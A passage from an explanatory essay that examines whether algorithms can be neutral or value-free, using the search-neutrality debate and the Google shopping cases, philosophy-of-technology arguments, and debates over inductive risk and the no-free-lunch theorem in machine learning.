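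The value of consistency also depends on the kind of error that remains. A hostile official harms the people he deals with, whereas a faulty formula harms everyone who fits the pattern, in every branch of the office. Porter suggests letting professional discretion temper the rules. This would make decisions less consistent and allow some favouritism back in, but a caseworker who noticed the weekly rents could stop an accusation. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how good the formula is and how far people can trust the caseworkers.

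### Whether a score measures a person's true risk

Most of these worries would matter less if every claimant had a true probability of fraud and the program estimated it closely. The score would then be right or wrong as a measurement of height is, regardless of who built the program or what choices they made. The Austrian public employment service gave roughly this defence of a model that helped it allocate job training, claiming the "highest objectivity possible" because the predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible".

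Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, quote this defence and argue that there are no such chances for a model to follow. Part of their argument is an old problem about comparison groups. Suppose that 2% of all claimants commit fraud, but 6% of self-employed claimants do, and 1% of self-employed claimants over fifty. A self-employed woman of fifty-five belongs to all three groups, and nothing in the data makes any one of these rates her own chance of committing fraud. Adding more facts about her does not help, because the group keeps shrinking until she is the only person in it.

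Small groups can also give absurd answers. Höltgen and Williamson imagine a lender with millions of records, in which only three people share a profile with a very high income and other favourable facts. Two of the three happened to default. A sensible lender would rely on the general pattern that people with high incomes usually repay, rather than conclude that the next such applicant has a two-in-three chance of defaulting. Using that pattern means deciding which other people count as similar to the applicant.

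The choice of training period also affects individual predictions. Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict incomes in the four largest American states, one on census data from 2017 alone and the other on data from 2014 to 2017. The two were about equally accurate on data from 2018, but even with the best-tuned models, about one prediction in ten differed by at least 10%. They also cite research on loan defaults, rearrests and medical diagnoses in which models with nearly the best possible average performance often disagreed about an individual by 20 to 40 percentage points. Those models were of the same type and used the same facts and objective function. If two equally good fraud programs gave the same claimant scores of 55 and 85, only the second score would lead to an investigation, though both programs would pass the test of sameness across users.

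If there are no true probabilities, it may seem puzzling that programs can learn from data at all. The usual theory says that the cases come from a fixed probability distribution, which the program gradually approximates. Höltgen and Williamson show that the theory works almost as well without one. They imagine an urn that holds every case, past and future. Someone draws l cases to train the program and leaves at least as many behind. For some of the possible draws, a formula's error rate on the remaining cases will differ from its error rate on the training cases by more than some margin ε. They prove that the share of draws in which this happens to any formula the program could choose is less than

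9 × (2l)^h / h! × e^(−ε²l/4),

where h measures how flexible the family of formulas is. When l is large enough, the last term outweighs the others and the share becomes tiny. So nearly every large draw is a good guide to the rest of the urn, and the proof only has to count draws.

The result describes error rates over many people and doesn't provide a probability for any individual. It also doesn't guarantee that a particular office's records are a representative sample. Investigators choose whom to investigate, and next year's claimants may differ from last year's.

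Other researchers are more hopeful about individual predictions. Höltgen and Williamson attribute to the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork a "march towards truth", in which better methods and more data bring predictions closer and closer to the real probabilities. One such method, multicalibration, adjusts a program until its predictions are right on average in many overlapping groups. Another, called Reconcile, finds people about whom two models disagree, uses the outcomes to determine which model is further off, and corrects it. Höltgen and Williamson object that the guarantees for these methods assume an endless supply of cases from the same stable source, so that the same kinds of people keep appearing, whereas a claimant with a unique profile appears only once. The methods can still settle disagreements about groups that are large enough to check, so the objection is strongest when a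 program's prediction is supposed to be about one particular person.

Höltgen and Williamson argue that a scoring program couldn't be estimating true chances, because nobody could calculate one for an everyday event. Their practical conclusion therefore holds even if true chances exist, as they might on interpretations of quantum physics that make the world partly random. Nobody observes an individual's probability, so nobody can check a score against it as they could check an estimate of the person's height.

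A further difficulty with fraud is that the claimant has usually either cheated already or not, so a 30% probability describes what the office knows and whom it has compared her with. If it has checked its past results, the office can truthfully tell her that 30 out of every 100 people with scores like hers turned out to have cheated. She may reasonably ask why it grouped her with those people. Höltgen and Williamson point out that the usual justification, a low average error, mainly benefits the office and the population as a whole, and is harder to defend to the person the office has singled out.

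## Whether a tool can be neutral, and neutral with respect to what

O'Neil wrote in her 2017 essay for Cato Unbound that there is "no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm", because people put their ethics into the goals they give a program. In one of the replies the magazine published, *Fairy Dust, Pandora's Box… or a Hammer*, Caleb Watney accepted that biased records can skew an algorithm and that people can use one for unethical ends, but he rejected the general claim. He asked whether a simple program that plays checkers contains a moral dilemma, and whether anyone needs to regulate matrix multiplication. In his view, algorithms "in the abstract" are morally neutral, like a hammer, and any moral weight they have depends on how people use them.

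Watney wanted the law to regulate algorithms according to their use, with much stricter rules for a program that recommends prison sentences than for one that suggests Tinder dates. He also thought a decision is no more or less serious because an algorithm helped make it, and that a wrongful imprisonment is just as tragic whether a judge's bias or a program's bias caused it. He worried that O'Neil's readers would adopt "bias fatalism", the belief that bias is inevitable and so not worth fighting.

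The two writers were partly talking about different things. O'Neil's definition covers only systems that learn from data and have a goal, so it leaves out matrix multiplication. Watney means the procedure apart from any goal, and the same fitting procedure can indeed serve a lender or a hospital. But before a program can refuse anyone a loan, people have to give it a goal, a set of records and a threshold. O'Neil allows that some ethical dilemmas are easy to resolve, but she says that every algorithm has one. The checkers program is a better counterexample to that claim, since it has a goal and can learn from past games, and it's hard to find an ethical dilemma in it.

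Laura Hudson took O'Neil's side in *“Neutrality” Isn't Neutral*. She starts from words such as "I" and "here", which make no sense apart from the speaker's position. She argues that data and definitions of success also reflect someone's position, and that the people who notice this least are those whom the default already suits. Calling a tool neutral then protects the existing arrangement. Her argument explains well why people mistake a value-laden program for a neutral one, but it doesn't show that every program favours somebody. The author of a checkers program has a social position too, and the program still doesn't seem to favour anyone.

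### The older argument about hammers and bridges

Philosophers of technology had been debating for decades whether a tool like Watney's hammer can be neutral. According to Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2020), most now reject the view that technology is value-neutral, though it remains common among engineers and the public. Miller takes the fullest defence of this view from the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who thinks that anyone who says an object contains values should be able to point to them.

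Pitt's test case is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and so to keep Black New Yorkers who depended on buses from reaching the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but both sides of the debate over neutrality use it as an example. Pitt imagines looking at the blueprint, where the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed are both numbers, and he can't see what makes one a value and the other not. He grants that engineers' decisions reflect values, but he considers this a trivial thing to say about technology because all human decisions do.

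Miller replies that a value can be present without being easy to see. He proposes that an object embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else would reasonably justify those features. His example is a city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping on it. A city could answer that armrests help old people stand up, so applying the principle means finding out why the bars are there.

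Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that objects last. A bridge keeps buses out long after its planner has died and public opinion has changed. Similarly, old software lasts because the people who wrote it have left and nobody dares to remove lines whose purpose they no longer know. In 2016, 1970s computers that ran on eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal.

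Pitt's challenge is easier to meet for a loan score than for a bridge. If a lender with accurate estimates refuses everyone whose chance of default is above one sixth, an outsider can work out that it treats a default as five times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. Pitt could reply that one sixth is only a number, like the height of the bridge. On Miller's principle, whether he is right depends on whether something other than that comparison explains the number. A lender with enough money for only six hundred loans might have arrived at the same cut-off without comparing the two mistakes.

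In *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (2013), David Morrow considers neutrality in terms of a technology's effects. He gives the neutrality thesis a more defensible form, then argues that even this version is false. Under this version, an invention can do harm on balance only if people have vicious preferences, meaning ones that deserve condemnation in themselves, or if decent people use it in ignorance. Even the Nazi gas chambers could be neutral in this sense, because without vicious people nobody would have built them.

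Morrow's counterexample is industrial fishing. A large fishery is hard to empty with traditional methods but easy to empty with industrial equipment. Once enough boats take more than their share, a crew that holds back loses income without saving the fish, so the stock collapses even if every crew wants only to earn a living. The equipment changed what crews chose to do by making large catches easier, without changing their preferences. Cheap hiring software could have a similar effect. If every employer in a town buys the same program, an applicant whom it scores badly may find no work there, even though no employer meant to shut anyone out.

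The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, an American technology-ethics institute, doubts that the crews are blameless. He thinks a fisherman who understands how overfishing works and carries on anyway deserves some blame. He says technology can also push people towards good conduct, for instance by making it cheaper to monitor catches and enforce a limit.

Pitt asks whether values are in the object, and Morrow asks whether bad results always come from bad or ignorant users. An algorithm could be neutral in one of these senses but not the other. Neither sense quite matches what a company means when it promises neutral search results.

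### Neutral with respect to an aim

In *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023), Milo Phillips-Brown counts a system as neutral only if no values external to its aim affect its results. One example is a tour guide who is supposed to show visitors the local attractions but takes them to shops that pay a commission. The guide is not neutral, because the guide's income is no part of showing people the sights. Another is a photocopier that will not copy banknotes, which is not neutral because protecting the currency is no part of copying.

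"Aim" here means what a thing of that kind is for, which may differ from what its owner wants. Search companies want profits, but something is a search engine because it finds relevant pages, not because it makes money. Without this restriction the definition would be useless, since a company that ranked pages purely for profit could call its engine perfectly neutral with respect to profit.

A search engine is therefore neutral only if relevance alone affects its ranking. Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine can meet this standard, because relevance has several dimensions. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane" and the engine finds two pages. A long page explains in detail how hurricanes form, describes an unremarkable storm called Hortense and discusses forest fires. A short page covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The long page is more informative, but the short page covers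 a more salient storm, and its other topic, tornadoes, is more similar to hurricanes than forest fires are.

An engineer might score the pages out of ten on each dimension. These scores are invented, but any scores with the same pattern would raise the same problem.

| | Informativeness | Salience | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long page | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Short page | 4 | 8 | 7 |

If all three dimensions count equally, the short page scores higher, by 19 points to 14. If informativeness gets 60% of the weight and the others get 20% each, the long page scores higher, by 6.4 to 5.4. When the other two dimensions split the remaining weight evenly, the long page scores higher only if informativeness gets more than half. The idea of relevance doesn't determine whether informativeness should get more or less than half, so the engineer has to decide on some other ground. Phillips-Brown calls such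 pages incomparable, meaning that neither is more relevant overall and they aren't equally relevant either.

Many pairs of pages are easy to compare for relevance. For the query "LeBron James", a page about the basketball player is more relevant than a philosopher's professional website on every dimension, so it ranks higher however those dimensions are weighted. When relevance doesn't settle the order of two pages, other values can supplement it by deciding which goes first. Other values can also override relevance by putting a less relevant page above a more relevant one. A search engine has to supplement relevance with other values, but its operator can always choose not to override it.

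All this assumes that no weighting is the correct one. Many philosophers accept that about concepts with several dimensions, but some don't. If a correct weighting existed but nobody had found it, an engineer who chose badly would be making a mistake about relevance, and wouldn't necessarily be letting another value influence the choice.

### Whether the searcher's purpose or a lottery could settle the order

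One objection is that the searcher's purpose settles the weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks. Two people who typed the same question with these two purposes would need different pages. Phillips-Brown agrees that a purpose sometimes fixes the weights completely. But a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose precise enough to choose between the long page and the short one, and even a few such searches make a fully neutral engine impossible. The company could rank first whatever most curious children click on, but that would put the majority's taste ahead of this child's.

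Another objection is that the engine could choose at random, since drawing lots seems inherently neutral. Phillips-Brown replies with the example of a newspaper that has room to interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws one name from all six, every candidate has the same chance, but a Republican is twice as likely as a Democrat to get the interview. If it tosses a coin to pick the party and then draws a name from that party, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both, and a search engine that drew lots among incomparable pages would face the same choice.

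The reply to the lottery is weaker than the reply about purposes. On Phillips-Brown's definition, neutrality depends on which values play a role, but the newspaper example shows only that people's chances can't be equal in every respect. An editor who drew one name from six because that was quickest would not obviously have preferred candidates to parties. Phillips-Brown could say that a preference for quick methods is itself a value. That would save the conclusion that search engines are never neutral, but make it less worrying.

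### Google and Foundem

The best-known complaint about search neutrality came from Adam and Shivaun Raff, who started the British price-comparison site Foundem in 2005. On 26 June 2006, Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the seventies, while staying near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft. The Raffs began a campaign for "search neutrality" and took their complaint to the European Union. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion. It found that Google placed its own comparison service at or near the top of the page and exempted it from the criteria that pushed rivals down. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four.

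Phillips-Brown uses the case as an example of overriding, because Google's financial interests put less relevant pages above more relevant ones. The Commission's objection was slightly different. In a passage of its decision that PYMNTS quotes, it objected that Google's own service was not subject to Google's relevance standards, but it did not object to the standards themselves. The decision therefore establishes that the service's position did not depend on relevance, but not that Foundem belonged in the top three or that Google's service was the less relevant one in every search. The Commission later said, in a statement that appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Antitrust*, that Google had displayed its service "irrespective of how good or relevant it was". That amounts to overriding in any search where a rival was better.

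American regulators saw Google's conduct differently. The Federal Trade Commission investigated for nearly two years, concluded that Google had changed its design to improve the results, and unanimously closed the case. Philosophers can explain what overriding would be, but finding out whether a company has done it requires evidence about how the ranking works and why it was designed that way.

The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and part of its reasoning resembles Phillips-Brown's, because the judges measured Google's conduct against what a search engine is for. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a general search engine is designed to index any possible content, so promoting only one type of specialised result, its own, involves "a certain form of abnormality". Google lost its final appeal in 2024. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Consent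 Order (Withdrawal)* (2026) dismissed Foundem's claim for damages in July 2026 after a confidential settlement.

### Global and local neutrality

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way", based on what it judges most relevant. If he meant that no value other than relevance affects the results, which Phillips-Brown calls global neutrality, his claim can't be true. A search engine can achieve local neutrality, which excludes only values of one kind, such as political opinions or the company's financial interests.

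A newer European law, the Digital Markets Act, in effect requires local neutrality. It forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule with its shopping, hotel, transport and sports results, part of a larger penalty announced in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, Google can comply by giving rivals the same prominence as its own services or by removing that prominence. Neither remedy requires a ranking free of all values. The Commission's test compares how Google displays the services, whatever its motive, so it could catch favourable treatment that no financial interest had produced.

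Local neutrality can still leave people with a fair complaint. Phillips-Brown imagines a search engine that gives a lot of weight to salience, for reasons unrelated to politics. Pages about a small, little-known political party therefore rank low, which keeps the party obscure. Less weight on salience would have reflected relevance just as well, so the party can reasonably ask why the company didn't choose that. A party whose pages were less relevant on every weighting would have no such complaint. Small businesses are in the same position as the obscure party, since they are usually less salient than large ones. Similarly, a chatbot promised to be politically neutral can favour some groups even if its makers didn't intend it to.

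Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality in itself is neither good nor bad. A search engine that refuses to return images of child abuse rightly overrides relevance. One that ranks suicide-prevention pages above equally eligible pages about suicide methods supplements relevance with a concern for life. Even favouring one's own products might be fair in a market of forty small search engines that were open about it, because users could easily switch. It is unfair in Google's case partly because Google dominates the market. Complaining that a ranking is not neutral therefore achieves little unless the critic identifies the value involved and how it affected the ranking. The same analysis answers Watney's bias fatalist. Some value must settle the order of incomparable pages, but it needn't be the one the company chose, and no one has to accept a value that overrides relevance.

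Local neutrality may be more defensible than this suggests. People who disagree about which values a search engine should serve can still agree that its owner's profits shouldn't affect the ranking, much as Porter's taxpayers accept rigid rules from officials they don't trust. Phillips-Brown could accept this, since neutrality is useful here as a limit on the power of a company that people have reason to distrust.

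### Systems with one sharply defined target

The argument extends well beyond search. A hiring program ranks people by qualification, which, like relevance, has many dimensions. A program for foster care might sort children into low, medium and high risk of abuse if they return home, but the idea of high risk doesn't determine whether that category begins at 10%, 21% or 50%. A program for pre-trial detention might combine the chance that a defendant will reoffend with the chance that he will miss his court date. If one defendant is slightly more likely to reoffend and another is slightly more likely to miss court, somebody has to decide how much each risk counts. Phillips-Brown thinks that many, and perhaps most, of the systems that affect people's lives have aims like these.

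But some programs have a single, precise target. Suppose a lender's program estimates the chance that a borrower will miss three payments in a row within a year. It reports a percentage without sorting anyone into categories, and the lender judges it only by its average squared error on later borrowers. It has no dimensions to weigh, no boundary to place and no second aim, so it avoids these sources of underdetermination. The one general argument left is that evidence alone never fully settles what to conclude. Philosophers have long debated this argument about science, and Phillips-Brown says only that if it works for science, it works for algorithms too.

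The checkers program also has one precise aim, to win. If two moves both guarantee a win, that aim doesn't determine which to play, and the programmer may have programmed it to prefer the quicker one. If that preference counts as an external value, then even this program isn't neutral, but nobody has a moral reason to care. If it doesn't count, Watney has found a neutral algorithm, and O'Neil's "every" is too strong.

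The lender's case is harder to call neutral than checkers because somebody had to make the target precise. Creditworthiness is a vague idea, and a lender could define its absence as missing three payments in a row or as failing to repay by the end of the loan, among other ways. A seasonal worker who falls behind every winter and catches up every summer is a bad risk on the first definition and a good one on the second. Phillips-Brown takes a system's aim as given but acknowledges in a footnote that the aim itself may favour some people over others. Even if the program were perfectly neutral in predicting missed payments, the seasonal worker could still ask the lender why it chose that target.

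## Whether learning from data can be free of values

A program that only estimates the chance of three missed payments still has to reason from past borrowers to new ones. Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, asks whether anyone could build such a program without relying on values. Records often reflect past injustice, and engineers often work for companies that want profits, but she sets both problems aside. She imagines a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests and asks whether even that engineer could keep values out. Her answer is no, at least for programs that learn from real data and affect real people. (A checkers program probably falls outside that group.)

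### Why the facts alone are not enough

Johnson starts with a picture of reasoning that the philosopher Louise Antony calls "Dragnet objectivity", after an American television series of the 1950s and 1960s. The show's detective, Joe Friday, wanted "just the facts", without speculation or emotion. People who call algorithms objective often seem to mean something similar.

But facts about past cases don't imply anything about a new one. Suppose that everyone in a lender's records who defaulted was a renter under thirty, and everyone who repaid was a homeowner over fifty. The rule that renters default and the rule that young people default both fit all the records, but they make different predictions about a 28-year-old homeowner. Records of young homeowners would help the lender choose between them. Even then, countless other rules would fit every recorded case but make different predictions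 about the next one, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

The difficulty goes back to Hume. Unlike a valid deduction, a generalisation from experience can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Hume's deeper worry was that experience supports predictions only if past patterns continue, and people's only evidence that they will is that they have so far. Assuming that new cases will resemble old ones doesn't help much either, because the twenty-eight-year-old homeowner resembles the defaulters in age and the good payers in housing.

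Every learning program needs assumptions that its data don't supply. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) disputes the belief that machine learning can draw conclusions without any theory, and traces this belief to a mistaken idea of scientific objectivity.

Defenders of objectivity can still point out that an assumption need not be moral or political. In 1977, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five standards for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call these epistemic values because they are supposed to lead towards the truth. Under the "value-free ideal", scientists may use epistemic values to decide what to conclude, but not social, ethical or political ones. An engineer who followed the ideal could prefer the rule about renters because it was simpler, but not because the lender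 disliked renters.

The ideal applies only to the step from evidence to conclusion. Both sides agree that other values may influence which questions scientists study or why a company wants a program. Johnson concentrates on that step because the ideal looks strongest there.

### Whether epistemic values are separate from the rest

Her first argument comes from Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher of science who proposed an alternative to Kuhn's list of standards. Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories, which Longino replaces with novelty. If accepted theories have ignored women, a scientist who insists on consistency will tend to keep ignoring them, while another may prefer novelty in order to avoid this. Longino concludes that the choice between the lists is partly political, even for a scientist who thinks consistency has nothing to do with politics.

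Johnson finds two arguments here, one of which concerns how people justify their standards. An engineer who picks a simple model over a flexible one can say that simplicity is an epistemic value, but someone can then ask why it should count for more than flexibility in this case. The answer will probably have to mention what the program is for and who will use it. Citing another epistemic value instead raises the same question again.

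The other argument is that what people count as simple depends on their society. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992. The clinical trials did not account for average differences in how men and women metabolise the drug, so the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, research on impaired driving showed that women were taking nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their system the next morning to affect their driving. It was simpler to assume one kind of patient, but that patient was a man because medicine treated men as the standard case.

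The example shows how a preference for simplicity can hide a social assumption. It is less clear whether it removes the distinction between epistemic and other values. The single dose was a factual error, and research on driving exposed it, not a change in anyone's politics. A defender of the ideal could say that the researchers applied a good epistemic value badly. Johnson could answer that they couldn't work out from simplicity alone which differences between patients to ignore, so they fell back on the habits of their profession. That may well explain why they made the assumption, but explaining it is different from justifying it.

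### How serious a mistake would be

Johnson's second argument doesn't require the line to be blurred. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, a company that makes buckles for seat belts should demand more evidence that they work than one that makes buckles for trouser belts.

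Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, describe how Douglas applied the idea to a study of whether an air pollutant is toxic. Scientists who wrongly conclude that it is toxic cause alarm and needless regulation, but if they wrongly conclude that it isn't, people get ill. A stricter standard of proof makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely, so whoever sets the standard has to compare the two harms. Douglas argued that scientists face similar decisions earlier in their work, when they choose a method or classify and interpret their data.

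Johnson gives the example of a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. If it turns on the lights in an office, an accuracy of 75% is inconvenient but acceptable. If it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, the engineers should demand near perfection. She writes that "there's no such thing as accuracy neat", because somebody always has to decide how much accuracy is enough. (Where the costs of the two mistakes are known, a formula turns them into a threshold, as it did for the German loans.)

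In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) identifies value-laden choices that developers make when they build a program to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. They first have to frame the problem. Predicting who will reoffend, for instance, is a different task from predicting who would stay out of trouble with some help. They then choose the data, which may mean using rearrests as a proxy for new crimes. When designing the program, they balance accuracy against how easily people can understand it, choose between definitions of fairness, and decide whether to present the result as, for example, a percentage or a label such as "high risk". Before anyone uses the program, they decide how much to disclose about how it works. Biddle concludes that these programs are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions are.

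Oliver Buchholz, a bioethics researcher in Zurich, disputes, at least for certain settings, the common view that only non-epistemic values can settle one of these choices, the trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding. Several of the others are made before the program starts learning or after it has finished. A defender of the value-free ideal could accept nearly all of Biddle's account and still maintain that the learning itself is free of values.

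### Sterkenburg's reply

In *Values in Machine Learning*, revised in December 2025, Tom Sterkenburg examines the learning itself. He argues that machine-learning textbooks are full of reasons for choosing one method over another that look epistemic, and that Johnson's argument leaves no proper place for them. He doesn't claim that the learning is value-free.

He first asks what "value-laden" means. An algorithm doesn't choose its own design, so he takes the word to describe the choices of the engineers who made it. He then borrows a distinction between causes and reasons from the philosopher Zina Ward. Values always have some causal influence on a program, if only because somebody thought it was worth building, so every program is trivially value-laden in that sense.

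Reasons are more informative, and they can be motivating or justifying. Ward imagines a politician who votes to expand healthcare for the elderly because he owns a nursing-home company, though he tells the public that the present system is unequal. The money is his motivating reason, and the inequality is a justifying reason. Similarly, an engineer might choose a simple model to go home early, which is not an epistemic motive, but the choice has an epistemic justification if the model is also the best one for the amount of data available.

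Sterkenburg then looks for epistemic reasons of both kinds in the design of learning algorithms. A program's assumptions about its subject can have an epistemic motivation. He uses the example of a chemist who has seen the crystals of one sample of a salt and believes that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. She can conclude that other samples of the salt will very probably have the same form. She needs both the observation and her belief about crystals to reach this conclusion, and she holds that belief because she thinks it is true.

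The general rules by which programs learn can have an epistemic justification. The most basic rule for sorting cases into categories is to choose, from a set of candidate formulas, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Learning theorists have proved guarantees for this rule that resemble Höltgen and Williamson's result about the urn. With enough training cases and a limited set of formulas, the chosen formula will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best one in the set. By a standard calculation, 8,500 cases are enough to choose among 1,000 formulas with a 95% chance of coming within five percentage points of the best formula's error rate. For a million formulas, about 14,000 cases are enough.

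The calculation gives a reason to prefer a simple set of formulas when data are scarce, whether or not the world is simple. That is an advantage, because the economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, writes that he knows of no serious basis for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. But the guarantee only covers how the chosen formula compares with others in the set, so if they are all bad, the chosen one will be too.

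With these examples, Sterkenburg rejects three steps in the argument from underdetermination:

1. The first is the step from "the data don't settle the conclusion" to "values must settle it". Beliefs about the subject can fill the gap, as the chemist's did, and it isn't obvious that such beliefs are values at all.
2. The second is the idea that values must take over wherever epistemic justification runs out. If Hume was right that no assumption about the future has an ultimate justification, moral and political values can't supply one either.
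3. The third is the claim that epistemic standards always take on the politics of the setting in which people use them. The theorists who proved the guarantees were trying to find out which methods learn reliably, and an engineer in any company can rely on their results.

He also concedes a great deal. His main example is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits, using zip codes from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Much of its design came from knowledge about images, which the designers used to limit what the program could learn. For example, a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others, and a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left.

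But they also made choices that were not dictated by facts about digits. They wanted the system to misread as few digits as possible, but their training method could not directly minimise the number of mistakes, so they minimised a squared error instead. They also had to choose the random numbers to start training from. Sterkenburg describes such choices as "epistemically unforced" and thinks every real learning algorithm involves some. Even the theoretical guarantees assume that all cases come independently from one stable source, partly because this makes the mathematics easier.

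He also grants that the trained program was inevitably value-laden, because somebody had to judge that mail from Buffalo was representative enough. In practice, engineers can't cleanly separate stating the problem from designing the learning algorithm, so he finds it plausible that social and ethical considerations also affect the design. He doesn't dispute the argument from inductive risk, which he notes is generally considered the strongest.

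Johnson and Sterkenburg therefore agree that nobody can build a real learning program from epistemic considerations alone. They disagree about whether those considerations have any independent standing. Sterkenburg seems right that they do, because it would otherwise be hard to explain why a good assumption about images makes a program better at reading digits, regardless of its makers' politics. But the non-epistemic reasons he finds within the learning step are mostly about convenience, and he leaves open whether those belong with ethical and social values. We would need a further argument to show that anyone has a moral reason to care about the random numbers from which training starts.

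### The no-free-lunch theorem

Ravit Dotan wanted an argument that didn't depend on particular cases. Dotan's 2018 conference abstract, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, notes that philosophers usually take their examples from politically loaded or practical sciences, which leaves them open to objections. *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (Dotan 2020) relies instead on a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem.

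To see how the theorem works, suppose a program trained on a lender's records must predict whether two applicants, Ann and Bob, will repay. The table gives the number of correct predictions for each of the four possible outcomes.

| Prediction | Both repay | Only Ann repays | Only Bob repays | Neither repays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both will repay | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Ann will repay | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
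| Only Bob will repay | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither will repay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every prediction is right half the time on average, no matter how carefully the program studied the records. The theorem extends this result to learning algorithms in general.

Dotan argues that, without further assumptions, accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one theory to another. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, would need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy, and she doubts that they have a purely epistemic one. She concludes that the natural solution is to use non-epistemic values. If she is right, choosing a theory on any subject involves those values, even for a reasoner without human limitations.

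Sterkenburg answers that the averages in the last column treat all four outcomes as equally likely, whatever the records show. That amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future, which would make learning from it impossible. If 90% of similar applicants repay, and Ann and Bob are no different, predicting that both will repay gets 1.8 answers right on average, and predicting that neither will gets 0.2. Other versions of the theorem don't need the equal weighting, but they prove only that every learning algorithm would do badly in some possible situation.

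Dotan is still right that learning requires assumptions. She maintains that the theorem raises a different problem from Hume's and from other kinds of underdetermination, whereas Sterkenburg considers it a more precise statement of the same lesson. Either way, an engineer can respond by making assumptions about borrowers that she believes are true. She makes them because she wants accurate predictions, so the theorem doesn't force her to consult her moral or political values.

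### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to people

The argument from inductive risk depends on somebody accepting a conclusion. In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey considered whether scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, never accept them, and let other people decide what to do. A program might do the same by reporting that a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending and leaving the decision to the judge.

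This is roughly how the makers of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts, describe its use. According to Johnson, their guide for practitioners has five steps: assessing the person, interpreting the results, making a plan, carrying it out and evaluating it. COMPAS is part of the first step. A judge could use the same score to refuse bail or to offer extra help, and these uses carry different risks, which suggests that the values come from the judge.

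Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that 30% is the right figure, and that this could also be a mistake. Defenders of the retreat answer that having a degree of confidence doesn't mean accepting anything. Their critics reply that real scientists aren't ideal calculators of probability and do accept hypotheses. Johnson allows that programs might come closer to the ideal than scientists do, but she doesn't try to settle the question.

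The retreat looks less promising for individuals, given the models that Höltgen and Williamson discuss. If equally accurate models can give the same borrower very different probabilities of default, whoever chooses the model also chooses the borrower's probability. That choice may be arbitrary and express no value, but it still has consequences for the borrower.

Johnson argues that even if the retreat to probabilities succeeds, it does very little to show that programs are free of values. Most programs also sort people into categories or trigger decisions, and organisations buy them for that purpose. Even when a program reports only a probability, people may treat it as a verdict. She cites evidence that risk scores influence judges' rulings, whatever the makers say about how judges should use them. The retreat also addresses only the argument from inductive risk. If Longino is right, values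 have already affected the design choices that produced the probability.

Manski recommends a more cautious version, in which researchers report a range of answers instead of choosing one theory. Suppose a lender accepted 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them defaulted. Nobody knows what the other 400 would have done, so the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 6%, if none of them would have defaulted, to 46%, if all of them would have. If the lender assumes that the people it refused were at least as risky as those it accepted, the lower figure rises to 10%. To narrow the range further, it needs more data or stronger assumptions.

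Such a range is perhaps as close as a program can come to reporting just the facts. It is also much less useful than a single number to someone who has to approve or refuse a loan today. Manski thinks that even with a range, values are unavoidable in decisions when the evidence is uncertain. Economists who study public policy usually write those values down separately, in a formula for social welfare, so other people can accept the range and reject the values.

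Johnson draws a practical conclusion from her argument. The statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum developed a way to make predictions of rearrest that are independent of race, and they left policymakers and ethicists to judge whether that was the right aim. Johnson answers the objection that an algorithm with a deliberate place for ethics is no longer objective. She replies that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if no algorithm can be value-free, engineers aren't at fault for failing to make one. Her reply depends only on the conclusion she shares with Sterkenburg.

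### How learning tools affect scientists' aims

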